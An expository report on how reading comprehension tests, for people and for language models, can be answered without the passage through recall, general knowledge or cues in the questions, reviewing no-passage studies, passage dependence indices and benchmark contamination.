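# Separating recall from comprehension when language models are tested on familiar texts

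## What a reading test is meant to measure, and how a right answer can arise without reading

A reading comprehension test consists of a passage and questions about it. American schools have used standardised tests of this kind since 1916, when the Kansas Silent Reading Test came out, and *Reading Comprehension and Its Assessment* (Rahman, 2013) traces complaints about them back to 1921. Developers of language models, the programs that generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use the same format to test how well a model handles a document that a user gives it.

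In both settings the tester treats the score as evidence that the answers came from the passage. But people can often answer without the passage, and a language model may have been trained on it or on a summary of it. In this report, comprehension means working out an answer from the text supplied during the test, and recall means producing an answer from what the test-taker had stored about that text before the test.

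### Four routes to one answer

For example, a question on Herman Melville's novel *Moby-Dick* (1851) might ask how Ahab, the captain of a whaling ship, lost his leg. The passage is a short extract from a speech. Ahab has promised a gold coin to the first man who sights a certain white whale, and he now tells the crew that "it was Moby Dick that dismasted me" and left him the "dead stump I stand on now".

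- A. In a duel
- B. From frostbite
- C. To a white whale that he was hunting
- D. In a fall

One person reads the extract, connects the stump with the whale and picks C through comprehension. Another skips the extract and picks C by recall, because she read the novel at school or saw the film. A third has never heard of Ahab but picks C from general knowledge, knowing that whalers chased large and dangerous animals in small boats. A fourth knows nothing about whaling but uses cues in the wording, noticing that C is the longest and most specific option and that it echoes the word "whaling" in the question. All four get the same mark, and their answer sheets don't show how they chose.

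A right answer can also come from luck. With four options, blind guessing is right 25% of the time on average, which is the test's chance level. A person who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest can expect a score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so knowing 40% of the answers yields 55%. Scores from guessing vary widely on short tests. Pure guessers average five right out of twenty, but about four in a hundred will get nine or more. These figures assume that all the options look equally plausible to the guesser. Someone who can rule out two wrong options as silly has a 50% chance without reading the passage, so experimenters have measured the actual baseline by giving people the questions alone.

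### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The definition refers to people but extends easily to language models. For a reading test, the construct is comprehension of a supplied text. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of that attribute.

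An employer who has applicants arrange blocks can do without this kind of evidence if the only aim is to predict good work, because that prediction can be checked directly. Comprehension has no such outside standard. Nobody can observe it directly, and any second measure of it would be another test with the same weaknesses. Cronbach and Meehl proposed treating the interpretation of a score as a hypothesis, deriving predictions from it and from its rivals, and seeing which predictions fail. They cite a test of mechanical comprehension on which high scores might have reflected familiarity with particular topics, such as gears. Researchers were able to reject that explanation by analyzing how the questions grouped together.

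Cronbach and Meehl also wanted the answer as a quantity. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives .16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity as defined. If the same test correlates at .60 with a performance that does call for creativity, a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity is 36%. The true share then lies between 36% and 84%. That range is wide, but it is more informative than a verdict that the test "is valid", which they rejected as the wrong kind of conclusion.

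Differences in scores that come from something other than the construct are called construct-irrelevant variance. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) divides it into two kinds. Construct-irrelevant difficulty lowers scores unfairly, as when a history test is so wordy that poor readers fail questions whose answers they know. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores, either through extraneous clues in the format of a question or through test material that some people already know well, such as a reading passage they have seen before or a sight-reading piece that a musician has already practised. These correspond to the option cues and the recall in the *Moby-Dick* example. Messick does not list general knowledge, and warns that what counts as irrelevant is often contentious.

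### Why understanding a text takes knowledge from outside it

Whether general knowledge belongs to the construct depends on what readers do when they understand something. Kintsch and Rawson's *Comprehension* describes an influential account developed by the psychologist Walter Kintsch. In this account, readers combine the meanings of words into propositions, small units such as "the valves open in one direction". They link the propositions into a network and organise it under larger topics. The result is the textbase, a record of the meaning that the text itself expresses. Readers combine the textbase with what they already know to build a situation model, which is a mental model of the situation the text describes. Kintsch and Rawson distinguish these levels for convenience and do not claim that the mind stores them separately.

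Their main example is a pair of sentences from a lesson on the heart. The sentences describe how blood passes from the atria to the ventricles through valves, which are gaps in the dividing walls that work like trapdoors and let blood through only one way. A reader with only a textbase could repeat the sentences by rote and report that they are about valves, but could not make correct inferences about how the heart works. Those inferences require knowing that the heart has two halves, each with an upper and a lower chamber, and the two sentences don't include this.

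An earlier section of the full lesson describes the layout, so some of the knowledge a reader brings to a sentence may come from a page earlier. But the lesson does not explain what a trapdoor or a wall is, and no text could explain everything it relies on. The extract from *Moby-Dick* never mentions a leg, so to answer from it, a reader has to know that a dismasted ship has lost its mast and apply that image to a man standing on a stump. Answering in the way the tester wants therefore also requires general knowledge.

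### Bias, or part of reading?

Test specialists have drawn opposite conclusions from this. One is that the test is biased, a label that comes from Peter Johnston's 1984 paper *Prior Knowledge and Reading Comprehension Test Bias*. On this view, if two pupils read equally well but one scores higher because they know about the subject of the passage, the difference is a fault of the test. The testing organisation ETS follows the same reasoning in its guidance for test writers, which advises them to avoid unnecessarily specialised words and lists subjects likely to bring in "construct-irrelevant knowledge". Core Knowledge, an American foundation that campaigns for more content in school curricula, objects to this guidance because it holds that good comprehension means being able to read about a wide range of things. On that view, removing the need for knowledge from a test removes part of what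 the test is meant to measure.

Both sides have to account for an experiment about baseball. In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) gave a baseball quiz to all 624 seventh- and eighth-graders at a Wisconsin school. Teachers read the quiz aloud so that weak readers would not lose marks for their reading. The researchers then formed four groups of 16, one for each combination of high (above the 70th percentile) or low (below the 30th) scores on the quiz and on a standard comprehension test. Each pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning in five parts. After each part, the pupil moved wooden players around a model field to act out what had happened, then retold it aloud. The researchers had divided the account into 197 propositions and counted how many each pupil retold.

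| Reading ability | Knowledge of baseball | Propositions retold (of 197) | Correct moves on the model field (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 131.5 | 31.4 |
| Low | High | 113.8 | 27.5 |
| High | Low | 68.4 | 18.8 |
| Low | Low | 48.4 | 13.9 |

Poor readers who knew baseball retold far more than good readers who didn't know the game. The pupils' moves on the field are perhaps more revealing than their retelling, because a pupil who puts the runner on the right base has built something like Kintsch's situation model, not just remembered the words.

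Recht and Leslie found a significant effect of knowledge and none of reading ability. Reading ability still mattered in their study, though much less than knowledge of the subject. Good readers retold 18 to 20 more propositions than poor readers at both levels of knowledge. The published means and error term give F(1, 60) ≈ 7.2 for the effect of ability on retelling, which would be significant if retelling had been the only outcome. Recht and Leslie did not report this figure because their joint test over all eight outcomes was not significant. Their groups also came from the two ends of each scale, which makes the effect of knowledge look larger than it would in an ordinary classroom.

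Weinert and co-authors at the Max Planck Institute for Psychological Research in Munich found a similar pattern in two studies of children, using a story about a soccer game. Neither study detected a significant difference between soccer experts of high and low general aptitude. Across many topics and tests, the link between knowledge and comprehension is more modest. Kim and Cao's *Content knowledge and comprehension* (2025) pooled 108 studies with 68,301 participants and found a correlation of .41. By Cronbach and Meehl's arithmetic, this makes about 17% of the variation in scores irrelevant if comprehension is defined as independent of knowledge, but none of it if knowledge counts as part of comprehension.

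Correlations don't show which way the influence runs, since people also learn by reading. Kim and Cao therefore pooled 55 studies in which researchers had taught content or prompted readers to use what they knew. Reading comprehension improved by 0.44 standard deviations overall, but by only 0.21 on standardised tests. Prompting readers to recall existing knowledge had a larger effect (0.66) than building new knowledge (0.19). In a classroom study of Australian eight-year-olds, summarised in Learning and the Brain's *The Complex Relationship between Knowledge and Reading*, lessons on a topic also helped pupils who read a related passage soon afterwards, but the benefit had begun to fade when they read it four weeks later. Knowledge can also hinder comprehension. *The Role of Background Knowledge in Reading Comprehension*, a review of 23 studies of primary-school children, lists readers' misconceptions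 among the factors that alter the effect of background knowledge.

The people who run large tests have not settled how background knowledge fits into the definition of reading. In the spring of 2021, the board in charge of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main national test in the United States, was revising its definition. According to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Status Report and Next Steps for NAEP Reading Framework update* (2021), members broadly agreed on text types, sources and difficulty but disagreed about background knowledge. Unlike the existing definition, the draft listed knowledge among the resources readers use, and some members worried that this changed the construct, meaning what the test is supposed to measure. A committee proposed dropping the planned video, audio and photo introductions to passages and keeping short written ones.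 In guidance that the National Assessment Governing Board (2021) also circulated, technical advisers held that the construct does not assume prior knowledge of a discipline. That position seems workable. Readers may use whatever they know, but no question should require specialist knowledge that the passage does not supply.

Another option is to measure readers' knowledge of the topic and account for it in the scoring. Rahman gave 160 eighth-graders four passages with eight questions each and asked them how familiar they were with the topics. Including these ratings in the statistical model changed the estimates of the pupils' ability. However, the pupils rated themselves after reading the passages, so the ratings may partly reflect how well they understood them.

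### Knowing the subject and knowing the text

The Wisconsin pupils who knew baseball did not already know the half inning described in the passage. Recht and Leslie had adapted the account from an earlier experiment and changed the teams and players, so a pupil had to read it to learn who scored. Their result therefore concerns general knowledge and does not support counting recall of a passage as comprehension. Any test needs to treat the two separately, because general knowledge carries over to other texts. A person who understands whaling will read any book about whaling better. Someone who remembers *Moby-Dick* can answer questions about it, but a score that rests on that memory does not show how well the same person would read an unfamiliar book. That person may have understood the novel well years ago, but the test was meant to measure the reading done today.

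Recall of a passage is not always easy to distinguish from general knowledge of its subject. If a passage about Waterloo comes with a question about who won, a right answer given from memory could come from that passage or from many other texts. The two are easier to separate in fiction, because the facts about Ahab's leg appear only in Moby-Dick and in what people have written about it.

With language models the distinction is harder to apply because of how they learn. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. In training it repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in enormous amounts of text, and after each round an algorithm shifts the weights to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. *Moby-Dick* is out of copyright and appears on many websites, and study guides, quotations and film reviews repeat its contents, so thousands of these small shifts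 reinforce the same material. The model may end up able to continue a famous sentence word for word, or to explain what happened to Ahab without being given a passage, even though nobody stored a copy of the novel in it. Researchers can measure how much text models have memorised in this way. The knowledge stored in a model's weights is called its parametric knowledge. It includes both general facts about whales and particular facts about *Moby-Dick*, stored in the same weights with nothing to distinguish them.

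A text is familiar to a model if the training data included all or part of it, or summaries or commentary about it. Text contamination occurs when the training data include the test passage itself, and item contamination occurs when they include the test questions and their answers. Either can occur without the other. For example, a quiz website may print the question about Ahab's leg with "C" beside it but leave out the extract. A model trained on that page could give the right letter while being unable to answer anything else about the novel. Text contamination can affect more questions, since it can help a model answer new ones too. Writing new questions about *Moby-Dick* therefore removes item contamination but not text contamination.

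## Giving people the questions without the passage

Of the four routes to a right answer, only comprehension needs the passage. Researchers can block that route by giving people only the questions, then counting how many they still get right. This is called a no-passage condition. The harder a question is to answer without the passage, the more passage-dependent (or less passage-independent) it is. Researchers had noticed the problem by the 1930s, and they have since run the experiment on school tests, college entrance exams and tests for diagnosing reading disorders.

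### How the experiment works

The researcher takes a published test, deletes the passages and leaves the questions and answer options unchanged. The participants may be schoolchildren of the age the test was designed for, though many studies use university students. They answer the questions knowing that the passages are missing.

The researcher then compares their average score with the chance level, 25% with four options or 20% with five. A score above chance shows that something other than the passage helped. To learn how much the passage adds, the researcher also needs scores on the same questions from people who had it. It is safer to get these from a second group of similar ability, because people tested twice may remember the questions.

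Researchers also look at each question separately, because an average can hide a mixture of questions that nearly everyone guesses correctly and questions that nobody does. A question can score above chance even when most people get it wrong. If 100 people guess blindly among four options, about 25 will be right, and 34 right answers are enough to put a question two standard deviations above chance. With 1,000 people, 278 are enough.

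Researchers can remove the questions as well as the passage. *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items* (Liang, 2019) describes an experiment by Sparfeldt and colleagues (2012) with 764 fourth-graders and questions from an international reading test. Some children got the complete test, some got it without the texts, and some got only the answer options. Children who saw only the options never beat chance. Those who also saw the questions beat chance on an informational text but not on two stories. On this test, then, the options alone were little help, and children did better by combining them with the questions and what they already knew. Removing only the passage does not separate these sources of help, or distinguish general knowledge of a subject from recall of a particular text.

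### From thirty questions to five major tests

In 1964, Preston carried out the first study to compare no-passage scores with chance. He gave 128 college freshmen 30 questions with five options each. Blind guessing would earn 6 right answers on average. The freshmen averaged 8.34, a small but real improvement, equivalent to knowing about 10% of the answers and guessing the rest.

Tuinman's study of 1973–74 was much larger, covering 9,451 pupils in the fourth, fifth and sixth grades and five major reading tests. Random guessing would have given a score of 25%, and average scores without the passages ranged from 32% to 50%. Pupils would get those scores if they knew between 9% and 33% of the answers and guessed the rest. Liang concludes that all five tests lacked passage dependence, but the problem is much milder in a test where pupils averaged 32% than in one where they averaged 50%.

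Pyrczak tried to find out what made questions guessable. In 1974 he gave 71 students at an inner-city secondary school questions about the main ideas of paragraphs they had not been shown, and 64 of them scored above chance. Half the students had received a hint that the right option is often the most general one, but they did not do significantly better than the others. Pyrczak doubted that background knowledge explained the scores, because most of the wrong options also seemed to be true statements. He attributed the scores to test-wiseness, which is skill in using the format of a test to gain marks. The students probably knew roughly what a main idea looks like even without the hint.

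### The passage dependence index

Pyrczak had already proposed, in 1972, a number to describe how far people can answer a question without its passage. As Liang quotes it, the formula is

*I* = *P*e − *P*m

where *P*e is the proportion of people who would be right by chance and *P*m is the proportion who are right without the passage. The index is zero when people do no better than chance, and it becomes more negative as the question becomes easier to answer without reading.

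Tuinman objected that this ignores how people do when they have the passage. His passage dependence index is

PDI = 1 − *d*po / *d*pi

where *d*po is the proportion of right answers with the passage out and *d*pi the proportion with the passage in. A PDI of 0 means that the passage makes no difference, and higher values mean that people need it more.

Two invented questions about the *Moby-Dick* extract show how the formulas work. Both have four options, so chance is .25.

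| Question | Right with passage | Right without passage | Pyrczak's *I* | Tuinman's PDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did Ahab lose his leg? | .90 | .60 | .25 − .60 = −.35 | 1 − .60/.90 = .33 |
| Why does Ahab call himself "dismasted"? | .40 | .30 | .25 − .30 = −.05 | 1 − .30/.40 = .25 |

The question about "dismasted" depends more on the passage than the question about the leg by Pyrczak's formula, because people without the extract barely beat chance on it. Tuinman's formula reverses the ranking. The question about "dismasted" is hard even for people who have the extract, so having it can't raise scores much. Guessing also limits the PDI. If everyone with the passage answers correctly and everyone else guesses at random among four options, the PDI is only .75.

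Correcting for guessing helps to separate a question's difficulty from its dependence on the passage. The corrected measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that is lost when the passage is removed. This share is (.90 − .60)/(.90 − .25) = .46 for the leg question and (.40 − .30)/(.40 − .25) = .67 for the other, so the harder question again depends more on the passage.

Hanna and Oaster used the term "context dependence" instead of "passage dependence" and proposed another index. The broader term is useful because a question's context includes more than its passage. If three other questions mention a whale, a captain and a missing leg, a reader can infer a good deal about the passage from them. The no-passage condition leaves the other questions in place, so a question may depend heavily on its context and still be answerable without the passage.

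In practice the choice of index often matters little. Hastings (1983), in *The Relationship of Passage Independent and Passage Dependent Test Items*, gave 71 fifth-graders a 60-question test without its passages and took the with-passage scores from an earlier large study. The indices of Pyrczak, Tuinman, and Hanna and Oaster ranked the questions in very similar order, as did a fourth that Hastings devised, so he used Pyrczak's, the simplest. Connor and Read likewise found a correlation of .95 between Pyrczak's and Tuinman's indices on 20 questions. Those two indices are likely to disagree when some questions are much harder than others, as in the invented example.

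### The SAT without its passages

In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave 61 undergraduates reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions exam. One group had the passages, a second did not, and a third had 15 minutes of coaching before answering without them. All three groups scored well above chance, and the coaching made no significant difference. Students who did well without the passages also tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and questions that were hard without the passages tended to be hard in normal use. Katz and his co-authors concluded that the task "substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension".

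A question about an author's attitude toward children, from a later study by Katz and Lautenschlager, shows how someone can answer without reading the passage. The options are concern for their moral integrity, idealization of their innocence, contempt, exaggerated sympathy, and envy. kitchen table math's *Wayne Booth and a different way to prepare for critical reading* (2011), a post on an education blog, reports that 83% of participants picked the first option and no more than 7% picked any other. Katz and Lautenschlager attributed this to the incorrect options, none of which describes a socially acceptable attitude toward children. A participant can see this without knowing anything about the author or the topic.

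The College Board introduced a revised SAT in 1994. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, had already tested similar questions on verbally able students at eight secondary schools. According to Education Week (1994), they gave the questions without passages to 350 high-school juniors and compared their scores with those of 10,000 students who had taken the new test in a trial. The juniors scored above chance but below the students who had the passages. If the 10,000 were more mixed in ability, the comparison understates how much the passages help.

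Powers and Wilson also asked the juniors how they had chosen their answers. The juniors most often mentioned picking answers that fitted with the other questions and reconstructing the missing passage's main theme from the whole set of questions. These strategies were also the most likely to lead to right answers. In *Answering the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions without the Passages*, a journal article from the same project, Powers and Wilson-Leung (1995) reported that students relied much more on such reasoning than on background knowledge. These self-reports are imperfect evidence, however, because people do not always notice when knowledge has made one option seem more plausible than another.

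In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, Katz, Johnson and Pohl (1999) gave students two parallel forms of the revised exam, after its introduction, with and without the passages. Students without passages again did much better than chance, and their scores correlated strongly with their verbal SAT scores. The researchers judged more than 60% of the questions to be flawed. They attributed the scores to outside knowledge, but they counted skill with multiple-choice tests as outside knowledge, along with knowledge of the subject and the world, so their explanation is closer to Powers and Wilson's than it first appears.

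### Tests for reading disorders

Psychologists also use reading tests to decide whether someone has a reading disorder. *Reading Comprehension Tests Vary in the Skills They Assess* (Keenan, Betjemann and Olson, 2008) describes one such test, the Gray Oral Reading Test, in which a child reads passages of 80 to 150 words aloud and then answers multiple-choice questions read out by the examiner. In 2006, Keenan and Betjemann gave undergraduates the questions from the test's third edition without the passages. The undergraduates beat chance on 56 of the 65 questions (86%), and on about 16 questions, more than three-quarters of their answers were right.

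Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues (2013) point to another of Keenan and Betjemann's results in *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test*. Children with a reading disability did as well as other children on the passage-independent questions but worse on the passage-dependent ones. Passage-independent questions therefore hide the difficulty the examiner is looking for.

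The Nelson–Denny Reading Test serves a similar purpose for older students and adults. The Law School Admission Council has used its scores in deciding who gets extra time on the law school entrance exam. The Nelson–Denny test has two forms, each with 38 five-option questions on passages from high-school and college textbooks. In 2010 Coleman and colleagues gave the questions without the passages to 253 typical college students, who answered 44% to 47% correctly. Random guessing would average 20%. Another 26 students, who were at risk of a learning disability or attention disorder, answered 41% correctly.

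Ready and colleagues gave both forms of the Nelson–Denny test, without the passages, to 115 undergraduates, a quarter of whom had a past diagnosis of a learning disability. The students averaged 16.4 correct answers on one form and 17.0 on the other, about twice the chance level, and those with a diagnosis did about as well as the rest. The students also took an intelligence test and a set of short reading tests. Those who scored above 120 on the verbal part of the intelligence test, where 100 is average, got 18 or 19 of the Nelson–Denny questions right, while those who scored 100 or less got 13 or 14. Reading skill also predicted the no-passage score, even after Ready and colleagues controlled for verbal ability and family income.

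Students also did better without the passage when its subject was science, answering 54% to 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 29% to 32% for the humanities. Ready and colleagues suggest that science courses vary less from school to school, so more students have seen the same material. Because the passages came from textbooks, some students may have read the same pages in class. Part of their score would then be recall of the text, but the experiment cannot separate this from general knowledge of science.

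### Which questions depend most on the passage

Liang's own experiment compares types of question. It used an English exam that vocational colleges in Guangdong, China, rely on for admissions. At two schools, 343 eleventh-graders each answered 15 questions with the passages and then 15 different questions without them. Liang swapped the two sets for half the students, so every question had scores both with and without its passage.

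In Liang's pilot, four of the 20 students got full marks on one part of the test because they had practised the questions before, which is a human version of item contamination. For the main study, Liang therefore mixed questions from two years' exams in each part. Liang also asked in each set whether the student had seen the material before, and discarded the answers of those who had. Without the passages, the average score fell from 10.1 to 7.0 out of 15 on one set and from 10.9 to 5.9 on the other. Blind guessing would give an average of 3.75.

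Liang classed 17 of the 30 questions as factual, meaning the passage states the answer, and 13 as inferential. The two measures of dependence gave opposite results.

| Type of question | Right with passage | Right without passage | Average PDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 76% | 49% | .45 |
| Inferential | 57% | 44% | .28 |

Students without the passage got fewer of the inferential questions right, so these questions depend more on the passage when scores are compared with chance, but the factual questions depend more on it according to Tuinman's index. Liang trusted the index, arguing that the inferential questions were too hard to be well designed. A better reason to trust it is that the factual questions still depend more on the passage after a correction for guessing, which allows for difficulty. The correction yields .53 for the factual questions and .41 for the inferential ones when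 applied to the averages in the table.

The evidence is modest because it comes from 30 questions on one exam. Eleven of the 17 factual questions had an above-average PDI, against 3 of the 13 inferential ones. This difference is statistically significant by the test Liang chose (*p* = .024) but not with a standard correction for small tables (*p* = .058). Earlier work mostly agrees. In a 1980 study of 80 pupils, Duffelmeyer found that about 67% of factual questions and 50% of inferential ones depended on the passage. On one form of the Nelson–Denny, students without passages also did better on interpretive questions than on literal ones, though Ready and colleagues found no such difference on the other form.

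Inferential questions require more thought, but they can be easier to answer without the passage because inference draws on general knowledge. A plainly stated detail, such as the name of a street, may be impossible to work out without the passage. A test made up entirely of such details would be highly passage-dependent but would require little more than finding the right line.

Vocabulary and main-idea questions had the lowest PDIs. The lowest, .03, was for a question about the meaning of "sparking" in the second paragraph, with the options "questioning", "knowing", "causing" and "learning". Students who knew the word could answer without reading the paragraph. Three main-idea questions came next, with values from .12 to .18.

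A story about "smile cards" was at the other extreme. The cards go to people who are helped, though readers would expect them to go to the people who help. Students averaged 4.3 out of 5 on its questions with the story and 2.1 without it. Liang suggests that surprising plots make questions harder to guess because common sense suggests the wrong answer.

### Does guessing make the test invalid?

Katz and colleagues had inferred from no-passage scores that the SAT was measuring something other than comprehension. Freedle and Kostin of ETS, which administered the SAT, disagreed in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994). They argued that people who can guess an answer without the passage may still read the passage when they have it.

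To support this, Freedle and Kostin tried to predict how hard questions from the SAT and other entrance exams were under normal conditions. Katz and Lautenschlager (1995) describe the analysis in their reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. It used 65 features, 46 describing the passage and 19 describing the question. Passage features sometimes accounted for more than half of the variation in difficulty, while question features accounted for little. If test takers had been ignoring the passages, passage features should have made little difference.

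This is good evidence that people use the passage, but weaker evidence that they understand it. Sorrells and Britton explain in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill* (1997) that some of the features concerned overlap between the passage and the question, such as words that appear in both an answer option and the text. Seven of the eight features that mattered concerned either the text or this overlap. A student can use the passage by scanning it for words from the options, perhaps without understanding it. Freedle and Kostin also selected their predictors step by step from a long list, which tends to exaggerate how well the chosen ones work.

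In an ETS memorandum, *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, Freedle and Kostin (1996) also argued that questions about the same passage give information about each other, so people can guess more right answers when there are more questions. This fits what Powers and Wilson's students said about reconstructing the theme. On this view, the no-passage condition partly creates the behaviour it measures, because people who can't read the passage have to assemble its theme from the questions.

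Katz, Blackburn and Lautenschlager tested this possibility in 1991. They gave 126 undergraduates main-idea questions from the SAT without the passages, and for some students they separated the questions about the same passage. Scores did not change significantly. This counts against Freedle and Kostin's explanation but does not rule it out, because separating the questions made clues harder to combine without removing them. According to Sorrells and Britton, Katz's group found that one question helped reveal the answer to another in about 25% of cases on the SAT. Katz and Lautenschlager also found that students without passages favoured the right answer on more than 60% of the questions used. Clues from neighbouring questions therefore probably explain only part of the guessing, and the question about attitudes toward children can be guessed without them.

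Both sides also cited the correlation between scores with and without the passage as support. Katz and his co-authors took it as evidence that the same unwanted factors affected scores in both conditions. Freedle and Kostin found that the correlation was stronger when a question had more neighbouring questions. They argued that people look for a coherent theme in either condition, which is part of reading. But general verbal ability would also help people in both conditions, so the correlation doesn't show which side is right. The same applies to Hastings's finding that scores on passage-dependent and passage-independent questions were closely related.

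Freedle and Kostin suggested testing more directly whether people with high scores come away with a coherent picture of the text. Sorrells and Britton tried something close to this with 347 Air Force recruits, who read 16 passages from the SAT and a military entrance test. The recruits answered multiple-choice questions and rated how closely pairs of terms from each passage were related. Sorrells and Britton compared these ratings with those of two experts who had read the same passage. They found that the ratings and the multiple-choice questions measured very similar things, which supports Freedle and Kostin. However, both measures also predicted the recruits' general ability and knowledge of the subject, so some of the agreement may reflect what the recruits knew before reading.

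Freedle and Kostin successfully rebut the inference that Katz and his co-authors drew in 1990. If people score 45% without the passages, then 45% of the marks could come from something other than reading. But when people have the passages, they may earn those same marks by reading.

Being able to answer some questions without the passage can distort a comparison between two people who both read it. Suppose a reader gets a share *c* of the answers from the passage and answers the remaining questions as well as they would without it, at a rate *g*. The expected score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*g*. In Ready and colleagues' study, *g* was about .49 for students with high verbal scores and .36 for those at or below average. If one student from each group gets 80% of the answers from the passage, their expected scores are 90% and 87%, a gap of three points. If each gets only 30% from the passage, the expected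 scores are 64% and 55%, a gap of nine points, although the two students understood the passage equally well in both cases.

The formula is a simplification, because the questions that people can guess may also be the easiest to answer from the passage. Still, it suggests that the problem is worst for people who get little from the text. The reply is therefore more persuasive for the SAT, whose takers are mostly preparing for college, than for a test meant to find people who struggle to read. Keenan and Betjemann's results with disabled readers are consistent with this. The reply also does not hold for individual questions. If 83% of people can answer a question without the passage, a right answer is almost no evidence that someone has read the passage, however good the rest of the test is.

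### Changes to the tests

Some newer tests remove particular ways of answering without the passage. According to College Board's *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?*, the digital SAT has one question for each short passage, whereas the paper version had several questions on a longer one. Students can no longer reconstruct a passage from its other questions, although they can still rule out implausible options. The fifth edition of the Gray test uses open-ended questions, which blind guessing hardly ever answers correctly but general knowledge can. In 2017 Charland and colleagues gave 39 undergraduates questions from three tests without the passages, and the students did better than chance even on the open-ended ones. The publisher's claim in PAR's *GORT-5* that the open-ended format "ensures that the items are passage-dependent" is therefore too strong.

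Ready and colleagues recommend commissioning new fiction for reading tests, so that no test taker can have seen it, and trying out every question without its passage before publication. The preprint *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks* notes that not all test makers run these trials and that the most rigorous version requires larger field tests.

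## Giving language models the questions without the passage

The no-passage experiment is easier to run on a language model than on a class of pupils. A short program can delete the passages, send the model thousands of questions and count the right answers. Researchers can also give a model the same questions with and without the passages, because it keeps nothing from one run to the next, whereas people may remember the questions from the first test.

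In the earlier studies, researchers trained a model on thousands of questions from one test, with the passages removed, then tried it on other questions from the same test. A model trained this way can learn to guess answers from habits of the question writers that a person would never notice. More recent studies give the questions to a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, without first training it on others from the test. Its right answers draw on knowledge stored in its parameters, which may include the passage itself.

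### Benchmarks with parts removed

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, complained that papers on reading benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models, often left out how well a model did without the passage or without the question. They measured this for five benchmarks by training small neural networks on altered data, in which they replaced either the question with a random one or the passage with gibberish that still contained the possible answers.

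| Benchmark | Everything | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test (missing names) | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| SQuAD (score for word overlap) | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

In the Children's Book Test, a model is given 20 sentences from a story and must choose the word missing from the next sentence from ten candidates. When the missing word was a verb, one network scored higher without the 20 sentences (55.7%) than with them (52.5%).

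CNN and Who-did-What both ask for a name missing from a sentence about the news. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that their networks had memorised facts about particular people in Who-did-What, and they credited CNN for replacing names with codes. But a CNN article contains 26 possible answers on average, and a Who-did-What question has only 3.5, so random guessing would score roughly 4% on CNN and 29% on Who-did-What. The networks therefore beat chance by more on CNN.

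The very low score on SQuAD may not carry over to language models that write their own answers. SQuAD asks for a phrase copied from a Wikipedia paragraph, and a network given gibberish in place of that paragraph has almost nothing to copy. A model that writes its own answers doesn't need to copy, and its training data normally includes Wikipedia.

In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on ten benchmarks in the normal way, then removed or scrambled parts of the test material in twelve ways. Putting the sentences in random order lowered BERT's score by an average of only 4.6% of its original value. Scrambling the words within each sentence lowered it by 21.5%, and scrambling all the words in the passage lowered it by 38.4%. BERT did not need to follow the grammar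 or the order of events to answer most of the questions it could answer.

Sugawara and colleagues also deleted the whole passage from five multiple-choice benchmarks. On MCTest, which uses short invented stories, BERT's score fell from 87.8% to 32.5%, not far above the chance level of 25%. On RACE, a collection of English exam questions for Chinese pupils, it fell from 68.8% to 41.0%. On SWAG, which asks for the most likely next sentence, it fell only from 85.4% to 71.7%. SWAG's options came from a language model trained on a collection of books that was also in BERT's training data, and Sugawara and colleagues suspected that this revealed the answers.

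They then scrambled all the words in the passages for 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly. BERT still got 75% right, but human annotators could find a reason for the right answer in only 30% of cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that testing questions on people can miss cues that a model can use.

### The effective number of options

Test writers cannot tell from an average score which questions to rewrite. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2023), in *"World Knowledge" in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, therefore measured how certain a model is about each question without its passage. They trained the language model ELECTRA on RACE++, an extended version of RACE, once with the passages and once without. The preprint, *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022), also gives the scores with other parts of the input missing.

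| What the model sees | Right answers on RACE++ |
|---|---|
| Options | 41.8% |
| Question and options | 57.3% |
| Passage and options | 68.2% |
| Passage, question and options | 85.0% |

With only the options, the model scored 17 points above chance, and adding the question raised its score by another 16. Removing the passage reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 46%, using the same correction for guessing as for the *Moby-Dick* questions. The version trained without passages on RACE++ also scored 54% on COSMOSQA, a different four-option test, so some of what it had learned applied beyond one set of exams.

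To judge a single question, Liusie and colleagues start from the probability *p* that the model gives to each option. The entropy *H* of these probabilities measures the model's uncertainty in bits, and the effective number of options *N* converts it to a more familiar scale:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

*N* = 2^*H*

If a model spreads its probability evenly over four options, *H* is 2 and *N* is 4. If it splits its probability evenly between two options, *H* is 1 and *N* is 2. If it puts all its probability on one option, *N* is 1. Liusie and colleagues also subtract the entropy with the passage from the entropy without it to estimate how many bits of uncertainty the passage removes.

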